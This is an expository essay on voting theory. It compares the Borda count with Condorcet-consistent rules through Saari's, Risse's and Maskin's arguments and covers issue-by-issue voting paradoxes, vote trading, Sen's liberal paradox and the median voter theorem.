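In Fred's election, Saari gets totals of 120 for Connie, 90 each for Barb and Deanna, 60 each for Ann and Elaine, and 30 for Fred. With six candidates, a lead of three Borda points corresponds to a basic margin of one vote. The three votes that took the group from Connie to Fred therefore split as follows:

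| Result | Margin | Basic part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barb over Connie | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Ann over Barb | 10 | −10 | 20 |
| Fred over Ann | 10 | −10 | 20 |

Without the cyclic component, all three results would be reversed and Connie would beat everyone. This example supports the Borda count, but it is an easy case because the election had no Condorcet winner to overrule. Removing the cyclic component is harder to justify when it means rejecting a candidate who beats all the others.

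### Condorcet's 81 voters

Condorcet devised such a case as an argument against Borda:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 30 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 29 |

A beats B 41–40 and C 60–21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count ranks B first, with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. Other positional rules don't put A ahead of B either. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 and 31. If a first place is worth 1 point and a second place is worth s, B leads A by 8(1 − s) points, so A can at best tie, when first and second places count equally.

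Saari uses the example to argue against Condorcet. The profile's cyclic coefficient is 19/6, which adds about 6.3 votes to A's margin over B. A won by one vote, so without the cyclic component B would have won by about 5.3.

Removing whole ranking wheels leads to the same winner. The 81 voters include ten copies of the wheel ABC, BCA, CAB and one copy of the wheel ACB, CBA, BAC. Taking these 33 voters out leaves 20 with the ranking ABC and 28 with BAC. They all put C last, and B beats A by 28–20. (The margin is now 8 and not 5.3 because the remaining 48 voters have a smaller cyclic component of their own, which favors B.)

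However, the outcome depends on what we remove first. Saari also thinks that voters with opposite rankings cancel. If we start with those, we remove one ABC voter with the CBA voter, the ACB voter with one BCA voter, and ten CAB voters with ten BAC voters. That leaves 29 ABC, 9 BCA and 19 BAC. No complete wheel remains, and A still beats B by 29–28. To make B win, we would have to put some of the opposite pairs back. So Saari needs a stronger rule than "remove the ties", namely that adding or removing a tied group must never change the result.

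### When do voters cancel out?

That rule is the premise in dispute. Saari supports it with an example of a two-candidate race, and *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (Risse 2005) quotes the example. If Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, we can pair off 40 from each side and let Sally's remaining five decide. When there are more candidates, Saari wants to cancel complete wheels in the same way as pairs of voters with opposite rankings. Opposite pairs already cancel in every pairwise vote, so only the claim about wheels conflicts with electing the Condorcet winner.

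Even supporters of Condorcet's criterion have some reason to remove the cyclic component. Any rule that treats voters alike and alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie for first place in a wheel, and also among the 33 voters we removed. If such a rule also elects Condorcet winners, the group of 48 chooses B, the group of 33 ties all three alternatives, and all 81 together choose A. This is a case of the reinforcement paradox, in which two groups could agree on a winner separately but choose a different one when they combine. Young and Levenglick proved that rules electing Condorcet winners can't avoid the paradox in general. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024), their proof needs at least three candidates and 13 voters, and with three candidates and up to seven voters there is a Condorcet rule that avoids the paradox.

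A supporter of Condorcet can reply that the voters in a wheel still prefer A to B by 2–1, even though the three candidates tie for first place. Kemeny's rule reflects this preference because it chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In the wheel of ABC, BCA and CAB, each of those three rankings agrees with five votes, but BAC agrees with only four. The wheel can therefore affect the result when the other voters are closely divided between ABC and BAC. Among the 81 voters, ABC agrees with 170 votes and BAC with 169.

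Saari thinks voters cancel whenever the alternatives tie, but a supporter of Kemeny's rule thinks they cancel only when every pair of alternatives ties.

### The exchange between Risse and Saari

Risse thinks both the Borda count and Kemeny's rule are reasonable, and neither side can refute the other. After Saari criticized one of his earlier articles, Risse replied in *Democracy and Social Choice* (2003) and developed the reply in the 2005 paper. He calls his version of Kemeny's rule the "Condorcet Proposal".

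Risse's main objection is that removing a wheel isn't neutral. For each pair of alternatives, it takes two votes from one opinion and one from the opposite opinion, whereas removing two voters with opposite rankings takes one from each. Risse generalizes the second case to any set of rankings in which the opinions on every pair balance exactly, and notes that both rules ignore such sets. To ignore wheels as well, we must already believe that voting should measure how high each candidate stands on the ballots. Someone who wants the ranking with the most support in pairwise votes has no reason to agree.

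Saari's own justification for removing the cyclic component is the symmetry of the wheel, which gives no candidate an advantage. Risse finds this puzzling. The symmetry may show that the wheel is fair to the candidates, but the question is which voters we can leave out without changing what the electorate wants.

Risse also answers the argument that voting on pairs discards the voters' consistency. He accepts it as an objection to plain majority voting, which can end in a cycle, but not to Kemeny's rule, which always produces at least one ranking. He adds that the Borda count asks voters for rankings, so a defender of Kemeny's rule may assume consistent voters too. If there is any doubt, the organizers can collect rankings instead of votes on pairs.

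Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, replies that the Borda count does work for voters with cyclic preferences, because their pairwise votes add up to a tie. He and Katri Sieberg used this in engineering decisions, where cyclic data occur. The reply corrects a factual error by Risse, but it doesn't show that wheels are neutral. It is also hard to reconcile with Saari's earlier claim that a cycle is the right result for a group of cyclic voters.

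Saari and Risse also disagree about sudden changes. Saari imagines 17,000 voters for whom Kemeny's rule ties ACB with BAC. One more voter can settle the tie either way, and so decide whether B finishes last or first. Risse answers that any majority decision can depend on one vote. Saari responds that the change can be as small as one voter in 17,000,001, and complains that Risse's word "reasonable" has little substance. Risse's argument is stronger here because one vote can also change the Borda winner, although the jump from last to first occurs only with methods that choose whole rankings.

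Risse is right on the main point. The claim about wheels describes well what the Borda count measures, but it isn't independent evidence that we should measure it.

### A majority's first choice can lose

Saari's premise implies that a candidate can lose even when a majority of voters rank it first, which many people will find hard to accept. In the earlier example with three ABC voters and two BCA voters, B beats A by 7–6 in the Borda count although three of the five voters rank A first. Felsenthal lists this as the "absolute majority paradox".

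We can derive the result from Saari's two cancellation rules without counting points. Add two CAB voters and two BAC voters, who cancel because their rankings are opposite. The electorate now contains two complete wheels of ABC, BCA and CAB. Removing them leaves one ABC voter and two BAC voters. All three put C last, and B beats A by 2–1. Anyone who thinks A should win because three of the five original voters rank it first therefore has to reject one of the cancellation rules.

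The majority can be much larger than three-fifths. Suppose a share p of the voters rank A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. With m alternatives, each of A's supporters gives A one point more than B, and each of the others gives B m − 1 points more than A. B gets the higher score when

p < (m − 1)/m.

With three alternatives B can overcome a majority of almost two-thirds, and with ten a majority of almost 90%.

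This formula also shows how adding alternatives can change the winner. In the five-voter example, everyone ranks C immediately below B. Without C, A would have won 3–2. Or suppose that 99 of 100 voters prefer A to B. If B's one supporter nominated 99 more candidates whom every voter placed just below B, B would win. Feld and Grofman likewise report that people can manipulate the Borda count through the choice of alternatives.

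Saari answers that other positional rules are worse. He has shown that any inconsistency of this kind that is possible under the Borda count is also possible under every other positional rule. With seven candidates, plurality voting allows more than 10⁵⁰ times as many combinations of conflicting results as the Borda count does. This is a strong argument against plurality voting, but not against rules that elect the Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner remains one when a losing candidate withdraws.

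### Strength of preference

The usual defense of overruling a majority is that a minority may care more. Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, regarded the Borda count as a rough measure of how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. The more options the voter ranks between the two, the stronger the preference probably is. On this view, the fact that new options change the result is not a defect, because they make the measurement finer.

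In *Balancing democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) try to measure how much is lost by following the majority or the Borda count when the two disagree. In their example, three voters hold the rankings YZWX, XYZW and ZYWX. Two of them prefer W to X, but X has 3 Borda points and W has 2. Following the majority loses one of X's three points, a loss of 1/3. Following the Borda count loses the majority's lead of one vote out of its two votes, a loss of 1/2. By this measure, the majority should decide this pair. In simulations with many profiles, majority voting also did better than the Borda count, but plurality voting did better than majority voting. The comparison gives the two principles equal weight and is made one pair at a time, so it leaves out cycles, the main difficulty with majority voting.

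Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, makes Dummett's idea more exact. Suppose an observer knows a voter's ranking but had no reason beforehand to expect any alternative to be better liked than another. Suppose also that the voter values one alternative highly, one moderately and one very little. If the ranking is AZB, the gap between A and B runs from the highest value to the lowest, but if it is ABZ, only from the highest to the middle. The observer should therefore expect a larger gap when Z lies between A and B. Maskin adds that this is all the observer can infer. The ranking doesn't show, for example, whether the gap is larger when Z is above both or below both.

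### Maskin's theorem

Arrow's independence condition excludes this information, so Maskin weakens it. Under his version, the group must rank X and Y the same way in two profiles if every voter ranks them the same way in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. This weaker condition still rules out plurality voting. Maskin's example is again a Republican primary, now with Trump, Kasich and Marco Rubio. Some voters rank Rubio first in one profile and last in the other. They never rank him between Trump and Kasich, so the group must keep those two in the same order, but plurality voting reverses them.

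Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with six others:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule produces a ranking for every profile. |
| Anonymity | If voters exchange rankings, the result stays the same. |
| Neutrality | If we rename the alternatives on every ballot, the result changes only by the same renaming. |
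| Positive responsiveness | If some voters move X up relative to Y, X doesn't fall relative to Y, and a tie between them turns in X's favor. |
| Ranking consistency | If several separate groups produce the same ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes first for all of them together. |
| Continuity | If X is at least level with Y in a series of profiles that approach a limit, X is at least level with Y at the limit too. |

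Ranking consistency is much weaker than Saari's premise. It doesn't apply to the 81 voters, because the group of 33 has no ranking without ties. Both Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule satisfy it. Maskin therefore derives the Borda count without assuming that wheels cancel.

The main idea of the proof appears when every voter holds one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB:

1. Suppose a third of the voters hold each ranking. If the group ranked A above B, then by neutrality and anonymity it would also have to rank B above C and C above A. A ranking can't do that, so A and B must tie.
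2. ABC and CAB voters both place A directly above B. Moving voters from one of these rankings to the other leaves their order and the number of alternatives between them unchanged, so A and B still tie. They therefore tie whenever exactly a third of the voters hold BCA.
3. By positive responsiveness, A ranks above B if fewer than a third hold BCA, and below B if more than a third do.

This is the Borda count. A BCA voter gives B two points more than A, and every other voter gives A one point more than B, so A and B tie when a third of the voters rank the candidates BCA. For other profiles, Maskin divides the electorate into groups in which similar symmetries determine the result, then combines the groups using ranking consistency and continuity.

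Supporters of Kemeny's rule have to reject the weakened condition. Suppose six voters rank the alternatives ABC and five rank them BCA. A beats B 6–5, and Kemeny's ranking is ABC. Then three of the ABC voters switch to CAB. Nobody has changed the order of A and B or the number of alternatives between them. But B now beats C 8–3 and C beats A 8–3, so A's win over B is the narrowest of the three wins in a cycle. Kemeny's ranking becomes BCA, which moves B above A, while the Borda count puts B above A both before and after the switch.

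A defender of Kemeny's rule could say that the switch is relevant, since A now loses heavily to C. A second weakness is the assumption that the observer can't tell the alternatives apart. Maskin justifies it by supposing that the group chooses its rule long before it knows what it will vote on. That makes sense for a planner comparing policies, but less sense for an election in which parties decide whom to nominate. If everyone knows that C is a copy of B, we learn very little about how much a voter dislikes A from seeing C ranked between B and A.

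Maskin doesn't treat the theorem as settling how to run elections. He notes that some people think strength of preference has no place in elections, and that it matters more in welfare economics. Foley and Maskin (2025) have since published a primer on voting systems that elect the Condorcet winner.

### Can voters manipulate the Borda count?

Inferring strength of preference from rankings also assumes that the rankings are honest. Suppose the three ABC voters in the five-voter example realize that B is about to win. They can vote ACB instead, and A then wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. But the two BCA voters may expect this and vote CBA to stop A. In that case C wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for B, although all five voters prefer B to C. The Borda count never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative when the ballots are honest, but it can do so when both sides vote strategically.

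Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule without a dictator sometimes rewards a false ballot when any of three or more alternatives can win. It is therefore more useful to compare how often this happens under different rules. Saari expected the Borda count to do badly, but found that it is the positional rule least likely to reward manipulation. Its equal steps make the boundaries between different results smaller, so fewer profiles lie close enough to a boundary for false ballots to change the result. This finding compares the Borda count only with other positional rules, and it covers how often manipulation can succeed, not how bad the results are.

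*Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, however, calls the Borda count "extremely sensitive to voter-strategy" and vulnerable to copies of candidates. It appears on a website that promotes range voting, a rival rule in which voters give each candidate a score, so I would treat its verdict with some caution. The criticism about copies is correct, as B's 99 extra candidates showed.

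Maskin cites a result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, with three alternatives, a wheel is essentially the only set of rankings on which nobody can manipulate the Borda count. Suppose the only permitted ballots are the wheel ABC, BCA and CAB. An ABC voter who wants to hurt B can't vote ACB, and switching to CAB would leave the gap between A and B unchanged and help only C, the voter's last choice.

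Manipulation may also do less harm than these examples suggest. Lehtinen (2015) reports in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that in his models, strategic voting makes the candidate with the highest total utility win more often under every common rule he has studied. Broadly acceptable candidates attract more strategic votes than candidates whom many voters oppose. This conclusion requires adding up different people's utilities, which Arrow was unwilling to do. But if it is right, a rule's vulnerability to strategic voting is only a weak reason to reject it on its own.

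### Resolving cycles without the Borda count

A group that wants to keep the Condorcet winner still needs some way to choose when there isn't one. Three rules do this differently:

- **Kemeny's rule** overrides as few pairwise votes as possible, which in a cycle of three means reversing the narrowest result.
- **Copeland's rule** ranks alternatives by their pairwise victories minus their defeats, whatever the margins.
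- **Split Cycle**, a rule proposed by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, finds the narrowest result in every majority cycle and discards all of these at once. Any alternative that no longer has a defeat against it is a winner.

This is how they compare with the Borda count in four of the earlier elections:

| Election | Borda | Kemeny | Copeland | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's 81 voters (A is the Condorcet winner) | B | A | A | A |
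| Condorcet's 60 voters | B | B | A, B and C tie | B |
| Saari and Merlin's 19 voters | B | A | A, B and C tie | A |
| Fred's election | Connie | Barb | Barb and Connie tie | Ann, Barb and Connie tie |

Copeland's rule produces a tie in a cycle of three, because each candidate has one victory and one defeat. In larger elections it can separate the candidates, but it treats a one-vote win the same as a unanimous one. Adding a near-copy of a candidate can also change the result. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a candidate just like C but slightly less popular joins, then B and C have two victories each and A has only one.

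Kemeny's rule and Split Cycle both use the margins, and they choose the same winner in a three-way cycle with no equal margins. Saari shows that Kemeny's ranking always puts the Borda winner above the Borda loser in such a cycle. With more candidates, the two rules can give different results. In Fred's election, Kemeny's rule reverses only Ann's win over Barb, which is enough to break every cycle and leaves Barb first. Split Cycle discards all the 20–10 results, since each is among the narrowest in some cycle. Only the unanimous results remain, which leave Ann, Barb and Connie tied, so the group would need a tie-breaker.

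None of the four rules elects Fred, Deanna or Elaine, and this is no accident. Suppose every voter prefers X to Y:

- Under the Borda count, X gets more points than Y on every ballot.
- Under Kemeny's rule, the chosen ranking never reverses a unanimous preference.
- Under Copeland's rule, X beats Y and everything that Y beats, so X has the better record.
- Under Split Cycle, the result of X against Y always survives, because a cycle can't consist entirely of unanimous results and so always contains a narrower one.

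If ballots are honest, a group can rule out inefficient results without removing the cyclic component, as long as it considers all the pairs before eliminating anyone.

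## Do separate votes on separate issues produce the same inefficiency?

Committees often decide several questions at one meeting, with a yes-or-no vote on each. These separate majority votes can also lead to an inefficient result, even though the proposals don't eliminate one another as they do in an agenda.

### Three projects

Suppose a council of three members votes on a bridge, a library and a park. Each project gives two members a gain of 1 and costs the third member 3:

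| Member | Bridge | Library | Park | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Member 3 loses from the bridge, member 2 from the library and member 1 from the park. Every project passes 2–1, and each member ends at −1. If the council had rejected all three projects, each member would have had 0. Approving all three is the only one of the eight possible packages that is Pareto-dominated.

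The members' preferences are separable, which means that whether a member wants one project doesn't depend on what happens to the others. A vote on the park is therefore also a vote between two packages, one with the park and one without it. If the council votes on the bridge, the library and the park in that order, it moves through four packages, which the members rank as follows:

| Member | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
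|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge and library | Bridge | Nothing | All three |
| 2 | Bridge | Nothing | All three | Bridge and library |
| 3 | Nothing | All three | Bridge and library | Bridge |

With "nothing" as C and "all three" as D, these rankings are ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. The rankings and the three votes are the same as in the smallest example of an inefficient agenda.

The packages also form a shorter cycle. The package of all three projects beats the bridge and library, because members 2 and 3 want the park. The bridge and library beat the bridge alone, because members 1 and 3 want the library. But the bridge alone beats all three projects, because members 1 and 2 each get 1 instead of −1.

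With an agenda, the inefficient result required a particular order of voting. Here the order makes no difference, because each project wins a majority whenever it comes up. A single vote between all three projects and none would avoid the inefficiency, because the council would reject the package 3–0.

Separate votes can produce inefficient outcomes with majorities as large as those under an agenda. If m projects together leave everyone worse off, each voter must oppose at least one of them, so their average support is at most (m − 1)/m. Two projects therefore can't both win a majority and leave everyone worse off. With ten projects and ten members, suppose each member loses 10 from one project, a different one for each member, and gains 1 from each of the other nine. Every project then passes 9–1, and everyone is worse off.

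### What the totals hide

Saari and Katri Sieberg, in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole* (2001), approach such results geometrically, by finding all the profiles that could have produced the same totals. Suppose two proposals each pass 60–40 among 100 voters. If y voters support both, then 60 − y support only the first, 60 − y support only the second, and y − 20 support neither. So y can be any whole number from 20 to 60, and a majority supports both proposals in only 10 of those 41 cases.

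With three proposals, each voter's ballot is a corner of a cube, with 1 for yes and −1 for no on each axis. As with votes on pairs of alternatives, the margins divided by the number of voters are the average of these corners. But transitivity doesn't exclude any corners here, since a voter can consistently support all three proposals or oppose them all. Separate totals for each proposal omit which votes came from the same person.

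Two well-known paradoxes come from this loss. Consider five voters and three issues:

| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Times on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 are a majority, but each loses on two of the three issues. This is the Anscombe paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, in which most voters are on the losing side of most issues. Suppose one party promises yes on every issue, another promises no on every issue, and people vote for the party they agree with on more issues. The "no" party wins 3–2, although on each issue a majority disagrees with it. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski.

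In the cube, the five voters' average is (1/5, 1/5, 1/5). A group of three voters who support everything and two who oppose everything would have the same average, so one can't tell the two groups apart from their vote totals. But in the second group, a majority would get its way on all three issues.

Neither paradox makes everyone worse off if voters care equally about every issue. More than half of all the votes cast are on the winning side, so at least one voter must win on more than half the issues. Large majorities also prevent the Anscombe paradox, which requires more than half the voters to lose on more than half the issues. More than a quarter of all the votes must then be on the losing side, which can't happen if the winning majorities average three-quarters or more. But the ten projects above each passed 9–1 and together hurt everyone, because each member had much more at stake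 in one vote than in the others.

Keeping each person's ballot together would distinguish the two groups of five, but it wouldn't help the council, because yes-or-no ballots don't show the size of a member's loss. Members would cast the same ballots if their losses were 1 instead of 3. Each would then gain 1 overall if all three projects passed, so passing them all would be better for everyone than passing none.

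### The theorem of Benoît and Kornhauser

Almost no other voting rule avoids the problem that majority voting has. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, prove this for elections to several offices in which the winner of each office depends only on how voters rank the candidates for that office. They assume that voters vote sincerely and have separable preferences over sets of winners, with no ties. Suppose every office has at least two candidates, and there are either at least three offices or two offices, one of which has at least three candidates. Then the only rule that never elects a Pareto-dominated set of winners is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favorite always wins every office.

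Referendums fit the theorem if we treat each proposal as an office with two candidates, "for" and "against". The voting rule may also differ between offices, give some voters more weight or require special majorities.

The proof for three offices uses pivots, like the proof of Arrow's theorem. Suppose each office has candidates A and B, and the voters switch from A to B one at a time, in a fixed order. Each office then has a pivot, the voter whose switch changes the winner from A to B.

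Suppose two offices have different pivots, and the pivot for sheriff comes earlier than the pivot for judge. If everyone up to and including the sheriff's pivot supports B for both offices, and everyone else supports A for both, then B becomes sheriff and A becomes judge. Each voter gets their preferred candidate for one office but not the other. If B's supporters care more about the judge and A's supporters care more about the sheriff, everyone would prefer A as sheriff and B as judge.

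If all the offices have the same pivot, who isn't a dictator, then there must be some office, say fire chief, that the pivot sometimes loses. Take ballots on which this happens, and arrange the other two offices so that:

- for sheriff, the voters before the pivot support B, while the pivot and everyone after support A, so A wins;
- for judge, the pivot and the voters before support B, while everyone after supports A, so B wins.

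The pivot's preferred candidates win both of these offices, and each other voter's preferred candidates win exactly one. If both results were reversed and the pivot's favorite became fire chief, the pivot would gain the fire chief, the earlier voters the sheriff, and the later voters the judge. Everyone would prefer this result if each voter cared more about the office gained than about the other two together.

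Two offices with two candidates each are an exception. With an odd number of voters, the majorities for the two winners must overlap, so at least one voter gets both favorites and the result is efficient.

Benoît and Kornhauser give an example with two offices, three candidates for each and plurality voting, in which every voter ranks the winning pair seventh out of nine. If preferences aren't separable, every voter can even rank it last. Suppose four equal groups have the favorite pairs A₁A₂, A₁C₂, C₁B₂ and B₁B₂, and each group votes for the candidates in its favorite pair. A₁ and B₂ each get half the votes for their office and win, although all four groups may think A₁B₂ is the worst pair.

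The theorem requires a rule to be efficient for every separable profile, so we can't infer from it how often inefficient results occur. Benoît and Kornhauser accept that strict inefficiency is unlikely in a large electorate, because almost any set of winners will be somebody's favorite. They make an exception for bodies such as the US House of Representatives, whose 435 seats allow 2⁴³⁵ combinations even with two parties. If some complete set of winners would beat every other set by majority vote, each of its members must also beat all rivals for the same seat, so seat-by-seat majority voting elects that set and the result is efficient.

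### Can vote trading help?

If members care more about some votes than others, they have a reason to trade. Member 1 of the council could vote against the library in return for member 2's vote against the park. Only the bridge would then pass. Members 1 and 2 would each rise from −1 to 1, but member 3 would fall from −1 to −3. The result would no longer be Pareto-dominated.

Vote trading, or logrolling, can also save projects that would fail in separate votes. If every sign in the council's table is reversed, each project gives one member 3 and takes 1 from each of the other two. Every project then fails 2–1, although each member would gain 1 if all the projects passed. Miller (1999), in *Logrolling*, sees this as the main argument for the practice in legislatures, where even worthwhile local projects rarely win a majority alone.

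James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that trading lets voters express how much they care and overcomes majority cycles. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, replied that trades can help both traders each time and still leave everyone worse off. Their example has six bills:

| Voter | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
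| 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, every bill passes 2–1. Voters 2 and 3 then agree to defeat X and Y. Voter 2 gives up a vote for X, worth 2, to get rid of Y, which costs 4, and voter 3 does the reverse. Two more trades of the same kind follow:

| Stage | Bills that pass | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | All six | 2 | 2 | 2 |
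| After voters 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | W, Z, T, V | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade on W and Z | T, V | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade on T and V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade leaves each of the two traders 2 better off and the third voter 6 worse off. Everyone trades twice and is left out once, so everyone ends up 2 worse off. If we look only at these four packages, the voters' rankings again form three-quarters of a ranking wheel. "All six" corresponds to C and "none" to D, so trading takes the voters through the same sequence as separate votes took the council.

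Miller compares the example to E. E. Schattschneider's account of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff, which the US Congress passed in 1930. Each legislator wanted protection for local industries, but as the coalition took in more industries, the benefit of joining it shrank and could become a loss.

The paradox depends on how people trade. Riker and Brams allow trades only between pairs, and each pair judges a trade as if the final vote came immediately afterward. In their example, all three voters could still agree to undo all the trades. Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, allow groups of any size to trade. Assuming separable preferences and binding trades, they prove that some sequence of profitable trades always reaches a point where no group can gain by trading again, and that the result there is never Pareto-dominated. But the theorem doesn't ensure that everyone ends up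 better off than before trading. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, report that in some cases even traders who look ahead to later trades can't reach any stable result.

Someone who controls how issues are combined can get a similar effect without any trading. Casella and Macé describe an example by Câmara and Eguia in which a different voter gains 3 from each of three projects, while the other two voters lose 2 each. The projects fail whether they are voted on separately or as a single package. But an agenda setter can cut each project in half and make three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. Two voters gain 0.5 from each bill and the third loses 2, so all three bills pass 2–1 and everyone ends at −1, as on the council.

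### Profitable trades and cycles

The cycles in these examples are to be expected. In *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, Bernholz (1973) showed that, with two issues and two options on each, majority preferences over the packages are cyclic if a majority can gain by logrolling. Miller's *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox* gives a short proof for any number of issues and options. Like Bernholz, Miller assumes separable preferences, but he also assumes an odd number of voters and no indifference.

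The proof is easiest to follow with yes-or-no issues. M is the package that follows the majority on every issue. Any other package goes against the majority on at least one issue. Because preferences are separable, a majority prefers the package that switches that issue to the majority's side and keeps the rest the same. So every package except M loses to another. If a majority also prefers some package to M, then every package loses to another. Since there are finitely many packages, moving repeatedly from a package to one that beats it must eventually return to an earlier package, which completes a cycle.

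The same argument shows that M is the only possible Condorcet winner. So if separate votes don't produce a Condorcet winner, trading can't produce one either, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock hoped. In papers from 1977 and 1981, Thomas Schwartz also linked trading to cycles. According to Casella and Macé, the later paper covers preferences that aren't separable.

Koehler, in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further and claimed that the conditions for vote trading and for majority cycles are the same. This is true if the traders form a majority, as any two of three voters do. But smaller groups can gain from trading even when there is no cycle, as an example from Casella and Palfrey shows:

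| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Both proposals pass 3–2, and passing both is the Condorcet winner. But voters 3 and 4 can defeat both by trading votes, which moves each of them from −1 to 0. Voters 1 and 2 can then trade votes to restore the original result. Trading leads back to the Condorcet winner here, but Casella and Palfrey prove that it doesn't always do so with more than three voters and more than two proposals.

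### Sen's liberal paradox

Separate decisions can conflict with unanimous preferences even if nobody votes. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen considered a group that leaves certain choices to individuals. Piggins and Salerno (2016), in *Sen cycles and externalities*, retell his example, in which two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

| Person | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
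| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If each has the right to decide whether to read the book, Prude declines and Lewd reads it. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, because Lewd would enjoy Prude's discomfort and Prude fears that the book would corrupt Lewd further. Respecting both rights and this unanimous preference gives a cycle in which "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", which ranks above "Prude reads it", which ranks above "Lewd reads it".

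Sen proved that the conflict is general. Suppose at least two people each have the right to settle the group's ranking of at least one pair of alternatives, and the group follows every unanimous preference. Then some profile of transitive rankings produces a cycle.

Saari explains this the same way he explains Arrow's theorem. The rule doesn't use what Prude thinks about Lewd's choice or what Lewd thinks about Prude's. If we replace these unused opinions with different ones, both people can have the same cyclic preferences, and the group's cycle is what they both want. The rule doesn't distinguish such people from the real Prude and Lewd.

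*Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2006) adds an interpretation based on externalities, the effects of a choice on people other than the person choosing. It calls a negative externality "strong" if somebody ranks the rejected option above the chosen one with at least one other alternative in between. Lewd's decision to read the book imposes a strong negative externality on Prude, who ranks "Prude reads it" between the two options. Prude's refusal imposes one on Lewd in the same way. Saari and Petron therefore see Sen's cycle as a sign that people are harming one another through their choices, whereas it is usually taken as a threat to the rights of the person choosing.

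With three alternatives, this must happen because people who have a right over one pair in the cycle agree with their own choice and with the unanimous preference. Since their rankings are transitive, they must disagree with the remaining result and rank the third alternative between the two in that result. Saari and Petron claim that everyone in the group suffers such an externality, but Piggins and Salerno show that this is true only of people who have a right over some pair in the cycle. They also show that it can fail even for these people when there are four or more alternatives and people are indifferent between some of them.

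Saari and Petron propose that people should lose the right to decide when their choice would impose a strong negative externality, and they prove that this prevents the cycles. They compare the restriction to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when somebody complains.

The main objection is that this makes a person's rights depend on other people's disapproval. Neither Prude nor Lewd could decide whether to read a book, because the other minds too much. The restriction treats offense at someone's reading like loud music at night, although rights exist largely to protect people from interference based on such offense. The measure of harm also depends on which alternatives are available. If the only options were that Lewd reads the book or nobody does, no other option would rank between them, and Lewd would keep the right to read it. Adding the option that Prude reads it takes that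 right away, although Prude's dislike of Lewd's reading hasn't changed.

The council's projects fit this interpretation better. If the payoffs are amounts of money, the two members who benefit from the bridge gain 2 between them, while member 3 loses 3. If the two had to compensate member 3, they would no longer want the bridge, and the same is true of the library and the park.

Other critics, who according to Piggins and Salerno include Robert Nozick and Robert Sugden, object to Sen's framework. They think a right is a freedom to act and doesn't give anyone control over how society ranks two states of the world. Lewd may pick up the book or leave it, and the group doesn't need a ranking. This view of rights removes the cycle but not the inefficiency, since Lewd still ends up with the book when both of them would rather Prude had read it.

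## How far can majority votes drift when policy has several dimensions?

The council could only approve or reject each project, but many policies, such as a tax rate or the size of a budget, are matters of degree and allow infinitely many proposals. The spatial model of voting represents each proposal as a point, on a line if there is one quantity to decide and in a plane if there are two. On a line, majority voting has a stable outcome under a mild condition. In a plane it usually has none, and a chain of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other.

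### One dimension

Suppose a town is voting on its library budget. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter likes one amount best, called the ideal point, and prefers the closer of any two amounts on the same side of it. Someone whose ideal point is 50 must prefer 60 to 70, but may prefer either of 40 and 70.

Duncan Black's median voter theorem says that, with an odd number of voters, the median ideal point beats every other amount. The median voter and everyone with a lower ideal point oppose any amount above the median, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for lower amounts. The core is the set of alternatives that no other alternative can beat under the voting rule in use, so here it contains only the median. With an even number of voters, the core runs from one of the two middle ideal points to the other.

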